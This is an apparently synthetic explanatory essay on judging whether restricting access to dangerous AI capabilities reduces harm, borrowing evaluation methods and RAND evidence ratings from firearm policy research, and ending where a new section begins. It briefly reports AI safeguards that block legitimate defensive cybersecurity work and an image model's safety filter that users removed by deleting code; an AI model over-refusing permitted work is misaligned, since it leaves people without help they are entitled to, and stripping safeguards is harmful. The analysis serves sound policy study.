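# Does restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities reduce harm? Evidence standards from firearm policy research

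## What has to be shown before a restriction can be said to reduce harm

An access restriction is any rule or practice that limits who can obtain a capability, or which parts of it they can use. Governments have long restricted firearms, poisons and explosives in the hope of reducing harm. AI developers now restrict systems that can help someone break into a computer network or work with dangerous biological agents, and legislators have proposed laws that would require them to. Usually nobody measures whether harm falls as a result.

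Firearm policy researchers have spent decades on a similar question, whether restricting access to guns reduces harm. Much of what they have learned is about method, such as how easily a comparison between two countries can mislead and how little can be proved from a handful of events. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, publishes evidence ratings that show how strongly the studies that meet its criteria support each claimed effect of a gun law.

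Restrictions on AI take three main forms. Capability gating means withholding a model, or some of its abilities, from the public while allowing others to use them. The AI company Anthropic does this with its strongest model for cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organisations can use it, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, while everyone else gets the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. Licensing means requiring official permission before someone may buy something, or before a developer may release a model. The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill described in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would require such approval for advanced models. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to verify who a customer is, and sometimes their purpose, before serving them. OpenAI has imposed such a rule on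 itself, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* mentions a government ID check for individuals who want its more sensitive cybersecurity abilities.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

In a hypothetical town with a graffiti problem, the shops agree to lock their spray paint in cabinets and sell it only to adults. Asked a year later whether the locks worked, the shopkeepers might make any of four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: staff kept the cabinets locked, fewer teenagers got hold of spray paint, fewer walls have spray paint on them, or the town has less graffiti of every kind.

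An AI developer can nearly always show that it applied its rule. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports test results in which OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6-Sol, responded to 1.5% of requests tied to advanced cybersecurity work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved customers, responded to 95%. This gap is good evidence that the restriction operates as OpenAI designed it, but it doesn't show how many would-be attackers were refused or what they did next.

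A restriction may not reduce the number of people with access, because people share and steal accounts. Even if fewer people have access, misuse may not fall. A developer could reject nine in ten applicants and still prevent no misuse if everyone who intended harm was among those it accepted. This could happen if the people most determined to misuse a model are also the most willing to forge their documents.

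A restriction can be said to reduce harm only if total harm falls, counted wherever it occurs. A developer may be able to see in its own records that misuse of its product has fallen. But an attacker it refuses may finish the job with another company's model, ordinary hacking tools or a hired accomplice, and the developer's records will not show that.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

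To show that a restriction reduced harm, researchers have to compare the harm that occurred with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the restriction. Say the town counted 100 pieces of graffiti in the year before the locks and 70 in the year after. If a wet summer would have brought the count down to 75 anyway, the locks prevented five pieces, not 30. Nobody can observe the 75, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from places that had no restriction.

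Confounding is the main danger in comparing groups with and without a restriction. A confounder is another difference between the groups that also affects the outcome. For example, a town might light its underpasses in the same month that its shops lock up spray paint. A researcher who compared its graffiti with that of a neighboring town that did neither would mistake any effect of the lights for an effect of the locks.

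People also respond to restrictions. Substitution means turning to another tool, supplier, place or method when one is blocked. Some of the town's teenagers, unable to buy spray paint, use marker pens instead. Wall owners still have to clean the walls, although pen may come off more easily. Circumvention means getting the restricted thing anyway. A sixteen-year-old asks an older brother to buy the can. The shop records a lawful sale to an adult, but the sixteen-year-old does the same damage to the wall as he would have done without the restriction.

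Difference-in-differences, one of the two main methods in studies of gun laws, compares the change in a restricted group with the change in an unrestricted group over the same period. If graffiti fell from 100 pieces to 70 in the town with locks and from 90 to 80 in its neighbour, the drops are 30 and 10, so the estimated effect of the locks is a reduction of 20 pieces.

That estimate assumes that both towns would have followed the same trend without the locks, and that the locks had no effect on the neighbour. Substitution violates the second assumption and makes the locks look more effective than they were. If four of the missing pieces of graffiti moved next door, the neighbour's count falls by only 6 and the estimate rises to 24, even though the locks prevented only 16 across the two towns. The same error can affect any study that uses one AI company's product as the comparison for another's,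 since users blocked by the first company may well switch to the second.

Synthetic control compares the restricted place or platform with a weighted mix of unrestricted ones, chosen to match it before the change. If no single town resembles the one with locks, a mix of 60% of one town and 40% of another might still have tracked its graffiti closely for ten years. If the mix has 90 pieces after the change and the real town has 70, the estimated effect is again 20. The UK Government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), official guidance on evaluating public programmes, lists both methods. Synthetic control needs a long record from before the change, which a model released a few months ago does not have.

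Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a village averages four pieces of graffiti a year, scattered at random, and locks halve that average. If a researcher accepts only a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, the locks will appear to work only in a year with no graffiti. With the locks in place, such a year occurs about 14% of the time. The other 86% of the time, the researcher would report no significant effect, even though the locks halve the harm. A null result from a low-powered study is therefore poor evidence that a restriction failed. Power falls further as the harm becomes rarer, and some of the most feared AI misuses have never happened.

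### From capability to harm

A restriction on access acts at the start of a sequence of events, and many steps can come between it and the harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this sequence the Misuse Chain and define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents. To misuse an AI system, a person first needs the AI capability and usually some other capabilities as well. The misuse then causes harm by some route, such as a fake image reaching the people it is meant to deceive. Afterwards, others respond by punishing the culprit or changing the rules. Society can intervene at any of these points, by modifying capabilities, mitigating the harm or responding to it.

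Their example of toxin design shows why an attacker also needs other capabilities. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises predicted toxicity, and changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined imitator could build a similar program. But to cause harm, someone would still have to make one of the toxins and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that controls outside AI, such as having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders, probably matter even more than controls on the model. They still favour restricting such models because they think it is better if fewer people are able to cause harm. *Protecting society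 from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the later version of their paper, keeps the framework and adds the screening of DNA orders as another example.

Restrictions on capability are blunt, in their account, because the supplier has to act before it knows what the user will do. A question about the best way to hack a given network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. Later interventions can draw on more facts. Restrictions can also be easy to circumvent. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had a safety filter that users could switch off by deleting a few lines of code. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computer, so its developer cannot later withdraw it or control its use.

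For these reasons, Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities mainly where interventions later in the chain are too weak, where the possible harm is large, or where the restriction can be narrow. They also point out that a supplier can alter a misuse without preventing it. For example, a company that can trace generated text to the account that requested it can help the police investigate, even if it didn't block the request.

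### Counting the harm avoided

Substitution is the step that developers' own figures tend to leave out, and a little arithmetic shows how much it can matter. The formula below comes from no published source. It is new here, and it is bookkeeping, with no theory of how attackers behave behind it:

harm avoided = A × b × (1 − s × k)

A is the number of attempted misuses, and b is the share of them that the restriction blocks. s is the share of blocked people who switch to a substitute, and k is the harm they do with it relative to what they would have done with the original. The unit of harm is one average misuse of the original.

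Take 1,000 attempts, of which the restriction blocks 80%. A developer that counts blocked attempts will report 800 misuses prevented. If half of those 800 people switch, and the substitute does 60% as much harm, the 400 who switch still cause harm worth 240 original misuses. The harm avoided is 560. Other values of s and k, with the same 800 blocked attempts, give very different answers:

| Share who switch (s) | Relative harm of the substitute (k) | Harm avoided |
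|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 800 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 560 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 152 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −64 |

In the last row, the restriction increases harm. This can happen whenever s × k exceeds 1, for example if most blocked users move to an unmonitored open-weight model and do more damage there than they could have done under supervision.

The developer can estimate A and b from its own records. It can observe almost nothing about s and k, because the switching happens on other people's products. Uplift studies give some information about k by measuring how much more a person can do with an AI system than with their other resources. If uplift is small, the substitute is nearly as good as the original and k is close to 1, so a restriction achieves little unless most of the people it blocks give up.

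The formula can also give too low a figure, because it leaves out people whom an identity check deters before they make an attempt and anything the police achieve by tracing an account. Circumvention lowers b only if the developer notices it. If the system refuses someone on Monday and they get in on Tuesday with a borrowed account, that should count as a failure, but the records still show Monday's refusal as a success.

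### What legitimate users lose

Even a correct figure for harm avoided does not settle whether a restriction is worth having, since nearly every restriction also stops people who meant no harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

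Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The paper's verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio inverts the fraction, but in its equation and later discussion a higher number means a better-aimed restriction. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented per unit of legitimate value lost. A product above 1 favours the restriction, before counting its running costs and its effects on privacy.

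Suppose that the 1,000 misuses in the earlier example sit among 100,000 legitimate uses, and that an average misuse does 50 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.5. If the restriction catches 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses, and completely stops every use it catches, the Targetedness Ratio is 40 and the product of the two ratios is 20. With the values of s and k used above, substitution lowers the average effect on a caught misuse from 1 to 0.7. The product falls to 14, which still looks favourable. But legitimate users can switch too, and if they do so on the same terms, the product returns to 20 while the harm avoided stays at 560. A favourable tradeoff therefore does not show how much harm has fallen.

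Counting refusals can overstate how much misuse a restriction prevents. In the same example, the restriction stops 2,800 requests, but 2,000 of them came from people with legitimate purposes. A developer that reported all 2,800 as prevented misuses would overstate even the number of blocked misuse attempts by a factor of 3.5, before accounting for switching.

In cybersecurity, restricting legitimate users can itself cause harm. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that the safeguards it uses to screen cybersecurity requests "can also block legitimate defensive work". A defender who cannot get help finding a flaw may leave it open to an attacker who found it by other means. Any resulting break-in should count toward total harm, but a record of blocked attackers would not include it.

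## How RAND rates sparse evidence on gun laws

From January 2016 to January 2026, the RAND Corporation's Gun Policy in America project graded claims that particular gun laws raise or lower particular harms. The project ended with the release of the fifth and last scheduled edition of its main report (RAND, 2026), which covers 18 types of policy. For each type, RAND looked for effects on deaths, violent crime, and lawful uses of guns such as hunting and self-defence.

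RAND's method is to collect published studies, decide which are good enough to count, and rate what they jointly support. For the first edition, Morral, Ramchand and colleagues (2018), in *The Science of Gun Policy*, had 67 studies that counted. The fifth edition has 207. (An earlier release, RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), put the first figure at 63.)

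### Which studies count

By the second edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, RAND had reviewed thousands of studies and kept 123. Each study needed data from before and after a law took effect, to show that the law came before its supposed result, and a comparison group that the law did not cover. RAND says it excluded studies only for their methods, never because of what they found.

Many gun studies fail this test because they are cross-sectional, meaning they compare states with different laws in a single year. *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials* (Hoch, Nabel and colleagues, 2026) notes that fewer studies follow states over time. RAND built the database partly to make this second kind of study easier, and it now covers state laws up to September 2025.

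A single-year comparison of states can confound the effects of gun laws with other differences between the states. States with strict gun laws may also have fewer gun owners, and in RAND's figures, household gun ownership statistically accounts for 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. Someone comparing suicides in strict and lenient states could therefore mistake the effect of ownership for the effect of the laws. Adjusting for ownership would not solve the problem, since Alaska and Colorado have far more suicides than other states with similar ownership.

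### The five ratings

RAND rates each combination of policy and outcome separately. It calls an effect significant if chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than 5% of the time, suggestive if the figure is between 5% and 20%, and uncertain above that.

| Rating | When RAND gives it |
|---|---|
| No studies | No study that met the inclusion rules examined the policy's effect on the outcome |
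| Inconclusive | Equally rigorous studies disagree, or a single study found only an uncertain or suggestive effect |
| Limited | At least one qualifying study without serious flaws found a significant effect, even if others found only uncertain or suggestive ones |
| Moderate | Two or more studies found significant effects in the same direction, and no study with equally strong methods contradicted them |
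| Supportive | Three or more studies, drawing on two or more separate data sets, agree on the direction of an effect and each found it at least suggestive, or a rigorous experiment found the effect |

RAND has kept this scale from edition to edition. Arnold Ventures, which funds the project, counts four levels because it leaves out the lowest, "no studies". Nearly every AI access control would fall at that level today.

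RAND's requirement for two data sets exists because gun researchers often use the same records. If deaths fell in one state for an unrelated reason, three teams using the same death records could all mistake that fall for the effect of a law.

The scale rates the strength of the evidence, not the size of an effect. A law that prevents many deaths can be rated "limited" if only one good study has examined it. RAND also describes the scale as relative, so "supportive" marks the best evidence available on gun laws. That evidence is still weaker than what a drug regulator would expect from a clinical trial.

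### What the fifth edition found

Napoletano (2026) summarises the ratings for a military news site in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. The ratings draw on studies published between 1995 and the end of 2024. Two of the laws in the table loosen restrictions. A stand-your-ground law widens the legal right to use deadly force in public, and a shall-issue law requires officials to grant a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria.

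| Policy | Effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safe storage where children could reach a gun | Fewer firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among the young | Supportive |
| Higher minimum age to buy a gun | Fewer firearm suicides among young people | Supportive |
| Higher minimum age to buy a gun | Fewer suicides of all kinds among young adults | Limited |
| Waiting periods | Fewer firearm suicides, fewer homicides of all kinds | Moderate |
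| Waiting periods | Fewer suicides of all kinds, fewer firearm homicides | Limited |
| Background checks by licensed dealers | Fewer firearm homicides | Moderate |
| Gun bans for people under domestic violence restraining orders | Fewer killings of intimate partners | Moderate |
| Permits to purchase | Fewer homicides, fewer or less deadly mass shootings | Limited |
| Bans on high-capacity magazines | Fewer or less deadly mass shootings | Limited |
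| Many other restrictions | Mass shootings | Inconclusive |
| Stand-your-ground laws | More homicides | Supportive |
| Shall-issue laws | More homicides and violent crime | Supportive |
| Most laws | Defensive gun use, hunting, recreation | Major gaps in research |

Some of the best-supported findings concern laws that loosen restrictions. These findings are also evidence about access, but tightening the same rules might not undo the harm, because people who bought guns or started carrying them in the meantime may keep their guns or continue carrying them.

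Raising the minimum age has supportive evidence for fewer firearm suicides but only limited evidence for fewer suicides overall, and waiting periods show a similar gap. The gap may reflect substitution, with some people who could not get a gun using another method. It could also be statistical, since a given number of prevented deaths is harder to detect among all suicides than among firearm suicides alone. Waiting periods show the reverse pattern for homicide, with a higher rating for all homicides than for firearm homicides. This is possible because the ratings depend on how many good studies found an effect, not on the size of the effect.

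Defensive gun use matters a great deal to opponents of gun laws, but almost nothing is known about it. A law could therefore have a well-supported benefit while its main alleged harm remained unmeasured. Nobody could then say whether the law did more good than harm, and RAND's rating isn't meant to measure that.

### Why the evidence stays thin

The United States has only 50 states, and a law that three of them have adopted gives researchers three cases to study. Many of the outcomes, especially mass shootings, are also statistically rare, so the yearly numbers fluctuate regardless of the law.

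States also tend to pass laws together. *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* (Murphy and Morral, 2026) describes how states responded to the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, which stopped them from requiring "proper cause" for a license to carry a concealed handgun. The affected states quickly banned concealed guns in more places, such as parks, bars and public transport. A researcher who compared violence before and after the decision would be measuring the combined effect of the looser permits and the new bans. The effects of two laws are harder to separate when the laws are passed closer together.

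Laws with the same name can also differ. Researchers often put all background checks on private sales into one class, although some states require the buyer to hold a permit and others require the sale to go through a licensed dealer. Grouping these laws gives researchers more states to study, and so more statistical power, but risks averaging two different effects. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, quotes RAND economist Rosanna Smart as saying that it is "really hard to say" what a law would do in a state that had never tried it, because laws and their implementation vary so much.

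The field also went without federal money for about two decades. Stevenson (2019), in *The Urgent Need for Legal Scholarship on Firearm Policy*, traces this to the Dickey Amendment, a condition Congress attached to health spending in 1996 after government-funded studies linked guns in the home with more firearm deaths. The amendment barred agencies from using research money to promote gun control but did not forbid research on guns. However, Congress also cut the relevant budget, and the agencies read the rule more broadly than most courts would have.

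Private money did not fill the gap. Insurers study car crashes and legal malpractice because they pay the claims, but federal law shields gun manufacturers from most lawsuits, so insurers had little reason to study shootings. Without government data, researchers estimated gun ownership from hunting permits, firearm suicides and subscriptions to *Guns & Ammo* magazine. Congress has provided $25 million a year for gun research since 2019, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government.

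More money can pay for better data on ownership, non-fatal injuries and defensive gun use. But it can't increase the number of states researchers can compare, and it won't help much with research on deaths, because the government already records nearly every firearm death.

### A test with invented laws

Researchers using the same death records have often reached different answers. *Justify your model*, by Schell, Morral and colleagues, lists published estimates of how laws on carrying guns affect murder, which range from a 5% decrease to a 7% increase. Grambsch estimated both a 1% increase that could easily have been chance and a statistically significant 6% increase, changing only how her model allowed for lasting differences between states. Averaging such results doesn't help, because they come from similar or identical data and differ mainly in their assumptions, some of which must be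 wrong.

*Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018) tested statistical methods on made-up gun laws to find out which methods could be trusted. The study used real yearly firearm deaths in all 50 states from 1979 to 2014. A computer randomly chose three, 15 or 35 states and gave each a random date for its made-up law. Because these laws had no effect on deaths, a sound method should find a statistically significant effect only 5% of the time.

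In other runs, the researchers altered the death counts so that the invented law raised or lowered them. The effect they chose would amount to 1,000 deaths a year if every state had the law, or about 3% of the national total. Ending all mass shootings would save fewer people. The effect was immediate in half the runs and built up over five years in the other half. The researchers tested more than 100 methods on 90,000 data sets each, with 5,000 data sets for each of 18 combinations of settings.

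Most methods produced far too many false positives. Standard difference-in-differences, with states weighted by population, showed a significant effect of a nonexistent law 62% of the time. The method treats each year as independent evidence, but a state's deaths in one year closely resemble its deaths the year before, so 36 years of data contain much less information than they appear to. With the correction researchers usually apply for this, the false positive rate was still 20%, and 29% when only three states had the law.

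Schell and colleagues guess, based on the methods in use, that the true rate of false positives in published gun research is closer to one in six than to the one in 20 that researchers claim. At that rate, an article that reports 30 tests of a law with no effect would contain five significant results on average.

The best method predicts a state's deaths from the previous year's and checks whether they depart from the prediction when the law arrives. It had a false positive rate of about 3%. But it usually missed the real effects, as its power in each condition shows:

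| States with the law | Power if the effect is immediate | Power if it builds up over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 15 | 27% | 12% |
| 35 | 50% | 22% |

Researchers normally aim for 80% power. Real studies would do worse than the table suggests, because the simulation supplied each method with the exact speed at which the law took effect and assigned laws to states at random, so the laws were unrelated to anything else about the states. Random assignment also means the simulation could not show how well each method handles confounding. The results apply to total firearm deaths, and other outcomes might need a different method.

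Studies with low power can miss real effects, and their significant results can be misleading. Suppose a law cuts deaths by 3%, and random variation gives estimates of its effect a standard error of 10 percentage points, meaning about two-thirds of them land within 10 points of the truth. An estimate must then show a rise or fall of almost 20% to be significant. An accurate estimate of 3% can't meet that threshold, and any significant estimate either exaggerates the true effect at least sixfold or gets its direction wrong.

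In this example, about five studies in 100 would find a significant fall in deaths and about one in 100 a significant rise. If journals publish only the significant results, roughly one published study in five will report that a law that saves lives increases deaths. In the simulation, when three states had the law and its effect built up over five years, 18% of the best method's significant results had the wrong sign. The share reached 37% for some other methods. With 35 states, the best method's share fell well below 1%.

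RAND can rate evidence as "limited" on the basis of one significant study, so some of these ratings may be due to chance. Eighteen policies and eight outcomes make 144 combinations. If no gun law affected anything and one sound study tested each combination, about seven would still reach "limited" at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and 24 would at a rate of one in six. RAND reduces this risk by discounting studies with serious flaws, but a single significant result from a low-powered study is weak evidence even if the researchers were careful.

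Schell and colleagues propose replacing the pass-or-fail test with Bayesian methods, which start from a stated prior belief and give a range of effects that fit the data. This avoids calling a useful law a failure because its result missed a threshold. But they warn that with fewer than three states, the result will be more or less the researcher's prior belief. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) later applied Bayesian methods to state firearm deaths from 1979 to 2019 in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*.

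### What "inconclusive" means

With power this low, an "inconclusive" rating is very little evidence about whether a law works. Schell and colleagues give the example of a law that 25 states have had for ten years and that has caused 5,000 extra deaths. They would not expect a study to find that law's effect statistically significant. Three separate studies, each with a 10% chance of detecting a real effect, would all miss it 73% of the time.

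RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) says that policies with inconclusive ratings "might well be quite effective". They might also do nothing, or do harm. An inconclusive rating therefore doesn't support passing a law or claiming that research has shown it to be useless.

RAND's ratings can rise even when a law's effects haven't changed. In the third edition, RAND found either inconclusive evidence or no qualifying studies on whether licensing and permit rules reduce mass shootings. In the fourth, it found limited evidence that they do, The Trace reported. In the fifth, RAND is more confident that permit-to-purchase laws reduce homicides. Much of the research on that question comes from Connecticut and Missouri.

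### Why adding up laws misleads

If single laws are too hard to study, researchers can combine them. Many score each state's gun laws as a whole and test whether states with higher scores have fewer deaths. Some scores are counts of the laws, and others use points that advocacy groups assign. A score makes use of every state and every change in the law, which raises statistical power, but Murphy and Morral think the drawbacks outweigh this benefit.

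Tiderman and colleagues found 24% fewer mass shootings for every 27 or so additional gun laws. Because they counted laws as if all were interchangeable, their result doesn't show legislators which laws to pass.

Scoring laws by points has the same defect. In 2013 the Brady Campaign, a gun control group, gave a state 11 points for background checks on all sales by unlicensed sellers, six for requiring owners to report lost or stolen guns, and five for letting officials refuse permits to carry. A state could repeal the last two laws, adopt the first, and keep its score. Anyone who uses the score to estimate an effect has to assume that this swap would not affect violence.

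Adding up points also assumes that each law has the same effect whatever other laws are in force. For example, a firearm registration law is assumed to have as much effect in Missouri, where gun laws are permissive, as in New Jersey, where they are strict. No permissive state has such a law, so there are no data to test this.

States with high scores may also differ from others in ways that reduce violence on their own, and a score can't separate the effects of the laws from those of a state's willingness to pass them. Advocacy groups give the most points to the laws they expect to work, so if deaths turn out to be unrelated to the score, the laws may be ineffective or the group may have given points to the wrong ones.

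Murphy and Morral object to some grouping of laws, but they would combine laws that should work in the same way, such as all those meant to ensure that buyers undergo a background check. They want researchers to state that reasoning openly. They also recommend statistical methods that shrink large but uncertain estimates when a study examines several laws at once. These methods make a spurious finding less likely, but they cannot separate the effects of two laws that states always adopt together.

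### Critics and safeguards

Gun-rights writers have attacked RAND over its funding. Williams (2026), in *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, argues that the outcome was never in doubt because Laura and John Arnold, whom he calls anti-gun billionaires, fund the whole project through Arnold Ventures. RAND discloses the Arnold grant, which began funding the project in June 2018. Before then, RAND paid for the work from unrestricted donations and its own income.

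The charge has some plausibility at first glance because the first edition came out before the switch and, by Stevenson's account, found enough evidence for or against only one gun policy. Later editions found much more. But the number of qualifying studies also tripled, which would lead to more ratings above "inconclusive" whoever paid for the review. The project has also produced results that don't suit supporters of gun control. The Arnolds' foundation helped pay for the 2018 simulation, which cast doubt on significant findings on both sides.

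Study selection leaves more room for reasonable disagreement, because RAND kept so few of the studies it looked at. Strict exclusion is defensible because weak methods can be badly misleading. But RAND's researchers decide by consensus which flaws are serious, and their decision can change a law's evidence rating from "inconclusive" to "limited".

RAND says it screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose them, puts its work through quality review and publishes its findings openly. It also published the code for the simulation. These safeguards let a critic look for a study that RAND wrongly excluded or misread, though they don't prove that every judgement was right. Finding such a study would be better evidence of bias than the funder's identity.

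### Asking experts instead

Legislators have to decide before the studies exist, and they often rely on experts. RAND therefore surveyed experts in 2016 and 2020 about the likely effects of gun laws. *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) reports the estimates of 173 people, including academics, congressional staff and advocacy groups' nominees. The survey covered the effects of 19 policies on ten outcomes, from firearm suicides to privacy. To reduce bias in the questions, RAND had staff at a gun control group and at the firearm industry's trade association review them.

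The respondents fell into two groups, 147 who favoured stricter laws and 26 who favoured looser ones. RAND did not draw a representative sample, so the group sizes are not evidence of which view is more common among experts. The groups had almost opposite opinions on most of the policies, but they mostly agreed on what laws should achieve, and both gave top priority to reducing suicides and homicides.

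The two camps disagreed mainly about the size of the laws' effects. Only six of 190 pairs of median estimates pointed in opposite directions. The camp favoring stricter laws often expected a law to change firearm deaths by 5% to 10%, while the other camp usually expected little or no change. If the true effects were as large as 10%, studies would detect them far more often than the simulation suggests. Schell and colleagues doubt that most laws have effects that large, because a typical gun law affects only a small group of people or a narrow set of situations.

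Smart and colleagues warn against treating these opinions as a substitute for research. The survey cannot rule out that experts adjusted their estimates to fit the policies they already favored. It is more useful for identifying which missing facts matter most to the dispute.

Experts disagree about how often people would substitute other means if a law prevented firearm deaths. If a law prevented 100 firearm suicides, the median expert among those who favor looser gun laws expected 50 additional suicides by other means, while the median expert among those who favor stricter laws expected four. For 100 prevented firearm homicides, the figures were 25 and two. So even if both groups accepted the same study of firearm deaths, the first would estimate that the law saved 50 lives from suicide and the second would estimate 96. Smart and colleagues recommend that funders prioritize research into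 which estimate is closer to the truth.

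## Australia's 1996 gun law and the trouble with comparing countries

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in the Australian state of Tasmania. Within two weeks the federal and state governments had agreed on common gun laws. Their National Firearms Agreement banned self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and governments bought the banned guns from their owners at market price. Owners handed in almost 650,000, about a fifth of all firearms in the country.

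The agreement also tightened licensing. Anyone who wanted a gun had to give a genuine reason, and self-defence did not count as one. Owners had to pass a safety test, register every gun and store it securely, and each purchase required a permit and a 28-day wait. Before 1996 the rules varied from state to state, and some states did not register rifles and shotguns.

Reuter and Mouzos (2003) thought the case should interest American researchers because every government in a federal system had made the same far-reaching changes at once, with a buyback much larger than any in the United States. American cities buy guns from people who choose to sell them and can then replace them. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* finds no sign that these programmes reduce gun crime, and can rule out a fall of more than 1.1% in the following year. Australia banned the guns it bought, and it has no land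 border and no domestic manufacturers selling to the public. Australia is therefore a good place to look for evidence that removing guns saves lives.

### A decline that began before the law

Scientific American's *What Researchers Know about Gun Policies' Effectiveness* reports that Australia's rates of gun homicide and gun suicide roughly halved in the seven years after the 1996 law. But the rate of gun deaths had already fallen from 5 per 100,000 people in 1980 to 2.7 in 1995, according to official figures in InDaily's *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017). A decline of 3% a year would have cut the rate by 19% in seven years without a new law.

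In 2006, Simon Chapman and colleagues therefore tested whether the decline had sped up by fitting one trend to the years up to 1996 and another to the years after. Total gun deaths and gun suicides fell significantly faster after the law. Gun homicides fell faster too, but chance could explain that difference. Comparing the trends isolates the law's effect only if the old trend would have continued without it. The effects of any other change around 1996 would be counted as effects of the law.

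Ten years later, Chapman, Alpers and Jones extended the data to 2013 in *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013*. They also reported trends for suicides and homicides committed without a gun:

| Deaths | Yearly change, 1979–1996 | Yearly change, 1997–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| By firearm | −3.0% | −4.9% |
| Suicide and homicide by other means | +2.1% | −1.4% |

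The second row changed more than the first. A researcher who used the other deaths as a comparison group would have to conclude that the gun law slowed the fall in gun deaths. That would be rash, since people who shoot themselves may differ from people who use other methods. But something other than the gun law was probably reducing violent deaths in Australia after 1996, and it may have reduced gun deaths too. Chapman and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the law caused the faster decline. Brown, in *Impact of gun law reforms on rates of homicide*, mentions better trauma care as another possible cause.

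The study found no evidence that people had switched to other methods. However, a general fall in suicide could hide some switching, because deaths by other methods could decline even if some people who would have used a gun used another method instead.

Mass shootings fell more sharply. Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings that killed at least five victims from 1979 to 1996, and none from 1997 to May 2016. At the earlier rate, Australia would have had about 14 in the second period, and the chance of having none would be about one in a million if such shootings happen independently. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but this calculation can't show whether the gun law or some other change caused the drop. The next such shooting came in May 2018, when a man in Osmington, Western Australia, shot dead six members of his family.

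### The same death records, different answers

Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun laws and sudden death*, used nearly the same figures as Chapman's first study but reached a much less favourable conclusion about the law. They fitted a forecasting model to deaths from 1979 to 1996, projected it to 2004, and compared the projection with the actual deaths.

| Yearly deaths per 100,000, average for 1997–2004 | Forecast | Observed |
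|---|---|---|
| Firearm suicide | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Firearm homicide | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Suicide by other means | 11.82 | 11.31 |

Only the gap for gun suicide was statistically significant. Baker and McPhedran concluded that the law had no effect on gun homicide. They thought it might have reduced gun suicide, but they suspected wider social causes because suicide by other means also began to fall after 1998.

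Their homicide result is weaker than it appears. The model explained only about half of the past variation in gun homicide, and Australia had just 54 gun homicides in 1998, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. Neill and Leigh later reran the analysis in two ways, once with a longer series and once with the logarithm of the death rate, which prevents a model from forecasting fewer than zero deaths. Each change strengthened the evidence that the law had reduced both gun suicides and gun homicides.

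Researchers on both sides had ties to the gun debate. Baker worked for the Sporting Shooters Association of Australia and McPhedran belonged to a women's shooting and hunting group, while Chapman had been a member of the Coalition for Gun Control. These ties are a reason to check their work closely, but the disagreement comes from choices that any reader can inspect. Baker and McPhedran kept the Port Arthur deaths in their data even though they believed removing them would have strengthened their case.

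Chapman and colleagues had remarked that anyone shown the figures and asked to guess the date of a major gun reform would pick 1996 to 1998. Lee and Suardi (2008) tried something similar in *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, using statistical tests to search death rates from 1915 to 2004 for years when the pattern changed, without specifying the date of the law. One test found a break in gun suicides at 1987, and another found breaks in gun homicides at 1951 and 1987. No test found a break at the time of the law, and Lee and Suardi concluded that it had no large effect.

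This approach avoids the need to choose a start date, which helps if a law's effects are delayed or people respond before it begins. But it assumes that a real effect would be large enough, and of the right kind, to register as a break. The 90% confidence interval for the 1987 break runs from 1978 to 2001, which includes the years of the buyback. Lee and Suardi also tested yearly growth rates. A buyback might well reduce deaths once, to a lower level, and that drop would appear in the growth rates as a single unusual year. A search for lasting changes in the growth rate can easily miss it.

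All of these studies follow one country through time, so none of them has the comparison group that RAND would require.

### Comparing states that lost more and fewer guns

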